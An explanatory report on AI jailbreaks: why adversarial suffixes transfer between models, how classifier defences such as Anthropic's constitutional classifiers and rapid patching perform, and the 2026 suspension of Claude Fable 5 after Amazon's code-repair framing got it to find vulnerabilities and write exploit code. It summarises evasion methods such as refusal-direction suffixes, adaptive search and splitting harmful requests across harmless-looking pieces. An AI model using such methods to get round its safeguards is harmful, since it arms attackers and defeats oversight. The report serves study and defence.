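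*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examined which features of the representations matter for transfer. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction", which is roughly the difference between a model's average representations of harmful and harmless prompts. Pushing a representation along this direction makes the model refuse, and pushing it the other way makes the model comply. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small models. The suffixes that transferred best were mostly those that pushed hard against the refusal direction, and the easiest requests to jailbreak were those that activated it least. Similarity in meaning between requests made little difference.

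This is a correlation across many attacks, so it doesn't show that any one suffix works everywhere. But it gives some support to the idea that models share a weakness. If many models decide whether to refuse in a similar way, an attack that disrupts this in one model is more likely than chance to disrupt it in another.

Ball and colleagues also found that transfer can work better in one direction than the other. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. But an attack that beats a strong model doesn't always beat every weaker one. If it did, then for any finite list of models that can each be broken by some attack, one attack would break them all, because an attack that broke the strongest would also break the rest. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B each failed on the other model,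 so transfer failed from the stronger to the weaker, whichever is which.

Text jailbreaks often transfer between models, but some other attacks hardly ever do. To explain the difference, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its representations directly. Suppose two networks compute the same two numbers, *p* and *q*, from any input, and both output *p*. Network 1 stores them in the order (*p*, *q*) and outputs the first entry. Network 2 stores them as (*q*, *p*) and outputs the second. Any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs. But adding 1 to the first stored entry raises Network 1's output by 1 and leaves Network 2's output unchanged, because in Network 2 that entry is *q*.

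The general version replaces the swap with any invertible linear map *Q*. The first network outputs *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is its representation of the input *x* and *w* is a list of weights. The second network stores *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and uses the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, so the two networks always give the same output. Adding the same δ to both representations changes the first network's output by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ, which is usually a different number.

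If *Q* is a random rotation or reflection, the attack that works best on the first network is equally likely to push the second network's output in the intended direction or the opposite one. The average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(π*H*)) times its effect on the first, where *H* is the number of entries in the representation. For 4,096 entries, this is about 1.2%.

The experiments mostly agree with this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Image alterations made for one classifier worked about as well on the others, while alterations to the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. They got a similar result when they inserted optimised numbers directly into language models in place of text. Internal attacks did transfer when two models' representations were closely aligned, as the mathematics predicts.

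The proof of perfect transfer for input attacks applies only to networks that give the same output as each other for every input, which two different commercial models never do. So it shows that text jailbreaks can transfer, not that they will. Gupta and colleagues also took 16 models that can read both text and images, optimised text suffixes on two at a time, and tried them on the other 14. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0% on some models to 100% on others. Models built on the same underlying language model as the two source models tended to be more vulnerable.

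### Using transfer to catch attacks

Defenders can also benefit when attacks transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that tests each prompt on a small draft model before it reaches the main model. The draft model generates 20 replies, which are hidden from the user, and a classifier checks each one. If the classifier flags more than 15% of them (at least four), the system refuses the prompt.

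The filter can work even if attacks don't transfer reliably. Harmless prompts almost never lead a draft model to write something unsafe, so even a few unsafe drafts are a warning sign. If each draft were an independent try, a prompt that succeeds on the draft model only 30% of the time would produce at least four unsafe drafts out of 20 in about 89% of cases.

Cai and colleagues compared the filter with the same classifier reading either the prompt alone or the main model's finished answer. With the better of their two draft models, the filter missed on average 32% fewer attacks than the classifier that read only the prompt, and 17% fewer than the one that read the finished answer. The improvement varied a lot between attacks and models. Against one of the two attack methods in the comparison, it was less than 8% over reading only the prompt. All three filters let through about 98% of harmless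 prompts. The draft filter took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to catch an attack, whereas waiting for the main model's answer could take more than five minutes.

This kind of filter would be particularly effective against an attack that worked on every model, because the attack would also work on the draft model and the unsafe drafts would expose it unless the classifier failed to recognise them. To get past the filter, an attacker needs a prompt that works on the main model but not on the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that such prompts are hard to design because the two models split text into tokens differently. But an attacker might not have to design one, since some of the jailbreak prompts in their tests produced no unsafe drafts.

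## If every known attack is blocked, is there a safeguard that blocks every attack?

Even if every known attack is blocked, there may be no single safeguard that blocks every attack. A developer can usually stop every attack on a finite list by combining the safeguards that stop each one. But the combined system will probably refuse more harmless requests, and it may still fail against an attack that isn't on the list.

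### Three mistakes in "we patched everything"

Suppose a company announces that its system is secure because it has patched all 40 jailbreaks that outsiders have reported. This is the optimistic shift, which is as invalid as the pessimistic one, but swapping the quantifiers may be only one of the company's mistakes. Let K be the set of known attacks.

"We have a patch for each attack" means ∀a∈K ∃s ¬B(a,s). It doesn't follow that any one version of the system has all 40 patches. The company may have put some in its chat app and others in the service it sells to programmers, or the retraining that blocked attack 30 may have undone the patch for attack 12. In either case, ∃s ∀a∈K ¬B(a,s) could be false. The company can easily check this by running all 40 attacks on the current version.

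Suppose the current version passes. Inferring "this system stops every attack" from "this system stops every attack in K" doesn't swap any quantifiers, because both statements are about the same system. The mistake is to generalise from a non-random sample. K contains attacks that somebody has already found and reported, and an attacker who knows that these no longer work will look for others.

A company might instead argue that skilled testers spent weeks looking for a jailbreak and found none, so none exists. A failed search is some evidence of that, but its strength depends on how likely the testers were to find a jailbreak if there was one. Suppose they had an 80% chance. Someone who was 50% confident beforehand that a jailbreak existed should drop to 17%, and someone who was 95% confident should drop to 79%. Since the AI Security Institute had broken every system whose safeguards it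 had tested by December 2025, the higher starting point seems more reasonable.

### When patches can be combined

Suppose safeguard s₁ stops attack a₁, s₂ stops a₂, and so on up to aₙ. An engineer can build a system that refuses a prompt whenever at least one of these safeguards would. The new system stops all *n* attacks, so the defender's conclusion is true for that list. The attacker's counterpart is to try every attack in turn, and both methods require a finite list.

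The safeguards must also not interfere with each other. Separate filters that read the same prompt meet this condition, because adding one can't make another miss an attack. Retraining a model may fail this condition, because it can change how the model responds to old attacks.

When filters are combined, their mistakes accumulate. If each filter refuses some share of harmless requests, the combination refuses at least the largest of these shares and at most their sum. With 100 filters that each refuse 0.05% of harmless requests, the total is between 0.05% and 5%. With 1,000 such filters, it could reach 50%, and it would be about 39% if their mistakes were independent. The total stays low only if the filters mostly refuse the same harmless requests.

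A patch that matches one exact text refuses almost nothing harmless, but an attacker can get around it by rewording the text. A patch that covers a whole style of prompt is harder to avoid and will catch more innocent users. The limiting case is the filter that refuses everything, which makes ∃s ∀a ¬B(a,s) trivially true. The claim worth arguing about puts a limit ε on h(s), the share of harmless requests that the safeguard refuses:

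∃s (h(s) ≤ ε and ∀a ¬B(a,s)).

Developers have to choose that limit. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, allowing only those that look very clearly safe, and calls this a "safety margin". For the launch of Claude Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. It later updated the model's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests than at launch. New attacks give developers a reason to block more. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives from a different set of Fable 5's classifiers as the company refined them "to respond to new threats".

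### Constitutional classifiers in 2025

Anthropic has made the best-documented attempt to stop universal jailbreaks while keeping the model practical to use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. Their "constitution" is a list of rules about what content is allowed. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to generate many example prompts and answers from these rules, rewrote some in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. The training therefore covered variations on known attacks as well as the original texts.

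Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%.

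In February 2025 Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. They could use a different attack for each question, but the prize for a universal jailbreak required one attack that worked on all eight. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal. Another's was borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions, and the other two did not meet the contest's criteria.

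The bounty and the public challenge took similar amounts of work, but only the challenge produced a universal jailbreak. Finding none in the bounty's 3,000 hours was therefore weak evidence that none existed, although the comparison isn't exact because the questions differed and Anthropic had revised the prototype in the meantime. The challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. And Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have responded to what it saw.

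### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed a gap between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attacks scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces of a prompt, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Each classifier might have detected the attack if it had also processed the other half of the conversation. The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

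This made the system need more computation, so they split the work into two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a *probe*, a classifier that takes very little computation and uses the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. When the probe rates an exchange as suspicious, the exchange goes to a second classifier that takes more computation, and the system decides based on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

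The second stage keeps refusals low because the probe's false alarms lead to another check instead of a refusal. If any filter in a stack can refuse, an attack has to get past all of them, but an attack on the two-stage system only has to get past the probe, because the second classifier checks only what the probe flags. The probe therefore has to flag far more traffic than the system eventually refuses.

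Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying testers to attack them with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. They called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it got more than five answers that counted. The last column covers jailbreaks that got all eight.

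| Design | Attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that got all eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 0 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 0 |

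The final design clearly uses much less compute, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final design were no better than the plain exchange classifier, and attempts were independent, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. Even at the first design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. In the table, refusals fall by about a third from the first design to the last. The 87% drop that Anthropic advertises is relative to the 0.38% it published in 2025.

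Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it when Anthropic published the results in January 2026. That finding depends on a demanding definition of "universal". Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier definition that only requires a jailbreak to work consistently on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk jailbreak of the final design would arguably meet it, since it got detailed answers to at least six of the eight questions.

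A zero in the table can be weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. In the third row, the paid testers found no jailbreak that got all eight answers from the two-stage system without a probe. But according to a footnote in the same paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero for the final design comes from the same kind of bounty and from about a third as many attempts.

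Later findings are another reason not to infer "none exists" from "none found". In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI had announced in February, evaded deployed classifiers almost perfectly. They called it the strongest jailbreak against such classifiers. Developers keep changing their classifiers, so this doesn't prove that the exact system from January has been broken.

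Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also weaken the argument that the remaining jailbreaks are less worrying because they make a model much less capable. Earlier evidence for that argument came from Cunningham and colleagues, who found that two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. When Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models, the small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Boundary Point Jailbreaking barely reduced the protected models' performance. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on this loss of performance when they argue that a model is safe.

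### Fixed disguises and adaptive searches

A published search procedure is a known attack, yet it can produce texts that nobody has seen before.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Nicola Franco, June 2026) evaluates two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy to cybersecurity. The attacks included six fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play, which alter every request in the same way whatever the model replies. The strongest attack was an adaptive search, in which a second language model writes several versions of a request, drops the least promising and rewrites the others based on the target's replies. Three other models judged the apparent successes, and an answer counted as a success if at least two of them found it harmful.

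| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises, share of attempts that worked | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Adaptive search, share of requests that worked | 11.5% | 6.1% |

Each request appears six times in the first row and once in the second, so the two rows count different things. The fixed disguises' 85 successes against Opus 4.8 came from at most 85 different requests, or 1.1% of the total. Per request, the adaptive search did at least ten times as well, not sixty. It also had several tries at each request and could learn from the replies, which is why defenders should worry about it.

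A defender who tested only the fixed disguises could truthfully have reported that almost none worked, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that the model was secure. However, the search isn't a universal jailbreak by the usual standards, because it failed on most requests and could write a different text for each one. Franco also notes that he didn't model a company's output filters and monitoring, which would reduce an attacker's success in practice.

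The 11.5% figure depends partly on the judges. One member of the original panel confirmed almost everything it saw, so an answer effectively needed only one other vote. In Franco's later revision, at least four of five new judges had to agree, and the search succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. The fixed disguises still worked in less than 0.2% of attempts, so the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks remained.

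Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came from giving no answer. Among the prompts each model answered, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Declining to answer is a legitimate way to stop an attack, so the lower overall rate is a real benefit. But Franco's test contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones Fable 5 also refuses.

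The revision also adds Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. A single persuasive rewording, with no search, worked on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1 and 0.4% of requests to Fable 5. But on child-safety requests, the adaptive search succeeded about half as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. The size of these changes is uncertain because Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, but they suggest that protection against an attack doesn't automatically carry over to the next version.

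The pattern extends well beyond Anthropic's models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

### Answering each attack quickly

Defenders can reply that they don't need a safeguard that stops every attack if they can respond quickly to each new one. Their policy can be written as a function *g* that assigns a patched system to each attack:

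∃g ∀a ¬B(a,g(a)).

Having a patching policy *g* that assigns each attack a safeguard that blocks it is equivalent to the weaker optimistic claim, ∀a ∃s ¬B(a,s), just as having an attacker's search procedure is equivalent to the weaker pessimistic one. Defending the policy on these grounds involves no quantifier shift, because the patched system may differ from one attack to the next. But the developer can apply *g* only after seeing the attack, so the attack may succeed for a while first.

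Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defender can learn from one example of an attack. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defender used them to retrain a filter that reads prompts. On average over three language models, this cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants the filter hadn't encountered by a factor of more than 15.

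Most of the improvement came from the imitations. Attacks using the original strategies or their variants succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter learned only from the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time with the full set of imitations. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also worked well against the original strategies but did much worse against variants. All the methods refused somewhat more harmless requests than before, though the increase was small for the retrained filter. The language models date from 2024. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design attacks around it.

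Fast patching can matter even if attackers never run out of new jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to find each jailbreak and starts looking for another only when the current one stops working. If the developer patches each jailbreak two days after its first use, the system is open to that attacker for 2 days in every 32, or about 6% of the time. If patches took 30 days, it would be open half the time. A harmful project that needs ten days of access would require five jailbreaks with the faster patches, and so about five months of searching.

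An attacker could shorten the project by finding all five jailbreaks before using any, then running them one after another. The developer can't learn from an attack that nobody has used or reported. But a patch for one jailbreak may also stop some of the others, so the outcome would depend on how much the five have in common. Programmes that pay or credit outsiders for reporting jailbreaks help because a developer may hear of an attack before anyone misuses it. Anthropic runs one for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Davies describes a similar arrangement in which his team reported attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and helped fix them.

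Peng and colleagues point out that patching is much less useful when a single answer can do serious damage, because the harm may come before the patch. Patching works better when misuse takes many exchanges, or when attackers first try a jailbreak on something minor, which gives the developer a chance to notice. The developer also has to recognise the harmful answer afterwards. Peng and colleagues assumed it could, but an attack that disguises the model's answers may prevent this too.

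## What did the jailbreak behind the suspension of Claude Fable 5 show?

The jailbreak showed that one technique could get Claude Fable 5 to do some cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. Nobody has published evidence that the technique unlocked a wide range of harmful requests, and Anthropic's tests suggest that weaker models could have done the same work. But those tests covered only what the technique had produced, so they don't show what else it could have produced.

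### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards. Alongside it, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to keep the public from using abilities that the underlying model had.

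Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. They presented a search for vulnerabilities as ordinary code repair. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which draws on several American news reports, reports that Amazon raised the problem with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

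Accounts of the next day differ. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a universal jailbreak.

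On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

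After two weeks of talks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means that something reaches a user or serves a purpose the government hasn't authorised. In a letter to Anthropic, reported by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters, Lutnick recorded the company's agreement to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity to it. He reserved the right to bring the controls back.

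### What each claim supports

As before, B(a,s,r) means that attack *a* gets system *s* to help with request *r*. Let *f* be Fable 5 as Anthropic launched it, *f*′ the version that returned in July, *a*\* Amazon's technique, and T the set of attacks that testers had tried on *f* by 12 June.

| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Amazon's technique got past Fable 5's safeguards for some requests | ∃r B(a\*,f,r) |
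| No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 | ∀a∈T, not (for most r) B(a,f,r) |
| Every safeguard in the industry has some non-universal jailbreak | ∀s ∃a ∃r B(a,s,r) |
| Fable 5 should return only once the jailbreak concerns were resolved | ∀r ¬B(a\*,f′,r), or ∀a ∀r ¬B(a,f′,r) |

Amazon's finding is compatible with Anthropic's report that testers had found no universal jailbreak, because a technique can work for some requests and fail for most. Concluding from Amazon's finding alone that Fable 5 had a universal jailbreak would be a mistake, because it generalises from some requests to most. It would not be a quantifier shift, since the premise and the conclusion are about the same technique.

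Anthropic claimed in its statement of 12 June that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak, meaning one that fails on most requests. This is the weaker of the two claims this report distinguishes, because the jailbreak can differ from one safeguard to the next. Anthropic then argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The argument is valid, because if every system has a narrow jailbreak and the government suspends every system that has one, then it suspends every system, even if each has a different jailbreak.

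But the argument depends on the government's standard, which the directive didn't state. Officials might have followed a rule that applied only when a narrow jailbreak was found in a model with much greater offensive abilities than its rivals. By Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5, such a rule would have covered Fable 5 and left most of the industry alone. GPT-5.6 Sol launched in July even though the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in each round of testing it, which suggests that officials weren't suspending every model with a known weakness. Anthropic's worry did have some basis. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* attributes OpenAI's staged release of the GPT-5.6 models to alarm over what had happened to Fable 5.

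A condition that Fable 5 should return only once the jailbreak concerns were resolved could be read in two ways. If the concern was Amazon's technique, Anthropic could meet the condition with a patch. If the concern was jailbreaks in general, the model would have to stop every attack on every harmful request before it could return. Anthropic regards that as impossible for any developer at present, so the suspension would have had no foreseeable end. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had patched the one technique and promised to cooperate on later ones, which fits the first reading. Lutnick's warning that the controls could return suggests that he didn't think the patch had ended the problem.

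### The case for acting on a narrow finding

A critic would have to know how the government reasoned to accuse it of a fallacy, and the directive gave no detailed reasons. Amodei reportedly insisted that the bypass was narrow, perhaps because officials were treating it as universal, or only because he expected them to. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which is hard to explain if officials were thinking only about Fable 5's safeguards. They may have been more concerned about who could access the underlying model, as Lutnick's later phrase about diversion suggests.

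There was a reasonable case for a suspension even if officials understood that Amazon's finding was narrow. When they heard about the technique, nobody could have known how far it extended. A narrow finding can also be evidence of a wider problem. Suppose officials thought there was a 20% chance that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap wide enough to expose its most dangerous abilities. Suppose outside researchers would find some bypass within two days 60% of the time if that gap existed, and 20% if it didn't. Amazon's finding should then have raised the officials' estimate from 20% to 43%.

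The finding would have meant very little under other assumptions. If researchers found some bypass that quickly 95% of the time when there was a wide gap and 90% of the time when there wasn't, the estimate would rise only to 21%. Anthropic's claim that every safeguard has narrow jailbreaks gives some support to the 90% figure. It doesn't establish that figure, because a jailbreak can exist for months before any outsider finds it, and Amazon took at most two days.

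Officials could also argue that a suspension is reversible and a successful cyberattack often isn't. If leaving Fable 5 online carried a 5% risk of a disaster that a suspension would prevent, suspending it was worthwhile as long as the disaster would do more than 20 times as much harm as the suspension. This calculation should count only the harm that Fable 5 would add, since an attacker could have used other models anyway.

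Critics of the suspension thought it did a great deal of harm. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, argued that defenders need the best tools to find and fix the same bugs that attackers are looking for. She and others sent the Commerce Secretary an open letter asking him to lift the controls. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts wanted the order withdrawn. If they were right about how much these models help defenders, a long suspension might have harmed software security more than the jailbreak did.

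The precautionary case is therefore strongest for a short suspension while the technique is tested to see how far it goes. The controls lasted 18 days. Part of that time was spent building and testing a patch, but outsiders can't judge whether the whole period was necessary without knowing what officials were worried about.

Financial Express, citing Semafor, mentions a suspicion in the government that a group linked to China had already used the technique. If so, even a narrow jailbreak could justify quick action. But the evidence for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic disputed it, adding that White House officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company.

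How the government reached its decision is a separate question from whether the decision was reasonable. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reports that he thought it didn't need one. A review might have brought in people who could compare Fable 5 with other models before the order went out. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

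### How well Anthropic's reply holds up

Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the finding minor. Amazon's interests are less clear. As the newsletter writer aicentral points out in *Investor and Informant*, Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, but it also sells competing models. So we can't tell much about who was right from the companies' interests.

Anthropic's own tests are the most important evidence for its position. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is correct, these particular answers gave an attacker nothing that other models couldn't provide.

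Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of attempts or explain how much help the models had, and both matter. Finding a flaw in a few lines that a tester has picked out is much easier than finding it in a large codebase. Anthropic could easily publish these details without revealing anything dangerous, and another team could then repeat the comparison.

The tests support the claim that every answer in Amazon's report was available elsewhere. Anthropic's critics could accept this and still worry that the same technique, applied to different code, would have uncovered vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. The best way to find out would be to collect code with such vulnerabilities and run the technique on it, with the original safeguards in place. Anthropic doesn't describe a test of this kind. Its statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities"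 is about what happened, and doesn't rule out that the technique could expose such capabilities on other code.

Anthropic's description of the finding also changed somewhat. On 12 June the company wrote that it had seen a demonstration that identified a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it disclosed that the finding also included exploit code, but still described the behaviour as a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. That description seems too mild given the list of permitted and forbidden uses that Anthropic published in July. The list classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, but developing exploits as a high-risk activity that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The demonstration may have been harmless, but it was arguably the kind of output that Anthropic had most reason to stop.

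Anthropic stated on 12 June that the US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The statement did not include success rates for the attacks they tried. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak when it searched in July, though by then Fable 5 had an additional classifier.

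Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement matters because the same department had imposed the controls. But CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own account, so the public has only Anthropic's summary. That summary concerns the safeguards as a whole, and strong safeguards can still have a bypass. It includes no judgement by CAISI about how serious Amazon's technique was.

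The best independent evidence comes from Moussouris, who says she is the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. Kahn (2026) writes in Fortune that Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Techzine reports her as saying that no jailbreak occurred. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. The technique got past safeguards that Anthropic accepts should have blocked the behaviour, if only as a precaution. Calling the request a jailbreak can still seem odd, because repairing code is a normal thing to ask of a coding model.

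The open letter is weaker evidence about the technique. Moussouris writes that professionals will stake their reputations on the view that "whatever the paper says", it can't justify weakening their defences. This shows how much the signatories valued the models, but if she alone had read the report, the others couldn't vouch for its contents. Techzine judges the jailbreak "minor" at most, but admits that it is relying on very limited knowledge of the details.

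A person who posts under the name Pliny also publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Both sides could be right, because someone can talk the model out of a refusal without getting past the separate classifiers. To settle the dispute, an independent tester would have to see the outputs and judge whether they were dangerous.

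Disputes like this one are common. In AI Frontiers, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and his co-authors complain that AI companies listen to outside testers but contest how severe the testers' findings are, and decide alone when to update safeguards. Their complaint is a reason to want someone outside Anthropic to check its assessment of Amazon's report, though it doesn't show that Anthropic misjudged the report.

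### A patch for one technique

Anthropic responded to the report by training a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

The 99% figure is for one technique. It doesn't measure how often other techniques would work, and those might present the same search for vulnerabilities differently or get Fable 5 to do something else entirely. The patch may still cover more than the wording in Amazon's report, because Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise the behaviour and not just the prompt. If it can do that however the user phrases the request, it will stop some attacks that nobody has tried yet. To measure that, testers would need to attack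 the new classifier with techniques designed to get around it.

Even for Amazon's technique, the "over 99%" figure doesn't show how many attackers would eventually succeed. If the classifier's misses were random, an attacker who kept trying would probably get through, unless Anthropic's monitoring detected the attempts first. If the misses all came from a few unusual codebases, most attackers would never succeed, however often they tried.

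When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so the user may get much the same answer. Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models could also identify them without a bypass. The patch therefore makes little difference to who can find those particular flaws. It is useful mainly if the technique could also have been used to find flaws that only Fable 5's underlying model can find, a possibility that Anthropic's tests left open.

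Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests from ordinary users during routine coding and debugging. This was hard to avoid because the technique resembles common programming requests. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 coding requests use the technique, and that the classifier blocks all 10 along with 0.5% of the rest. It would block about 510 requests, 98% of them harmless. Anthropic's July list includes debugging and fixing simple vulnerabilities among the benign uses that the classifiers aren't intended to block.

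Security professionals are among the people most likely to trigger such a classifier. In a later post, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and wanted companies to give defenders broad access as quickly as possible. Developers could block fewer defenders by verifying who their users are. Anthropic plans to keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

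### From "universal or not" to degrees of severity

Much of the argument in June was about whether the jailbreak was universal, but how dangerous a jailbreak is depends mostly on other things. A technique that works on only one kind of request could be disastrous if it reliably got the model to find serious new flaws in widely used software. If free tools can already do everything a jailbreak unlocks, it might help nobody, even if it unlocks dozens of tasks.

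Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale of July 2026 has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Breadth is one of four axes, alongside capability gain (how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools), ease of weaponisation (how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack) and discoverability (how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak).

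An assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which further review can raise but not lower. One reason to raise it is a single output dangerous enough to need a response on its own, such as a critical new vulnerability in widely deployed software. Anthropic specifies that this applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. So by Anthropic's own standard, calling a jailbreak narrow, as the company did in June, isn't enough to show that it is minor.

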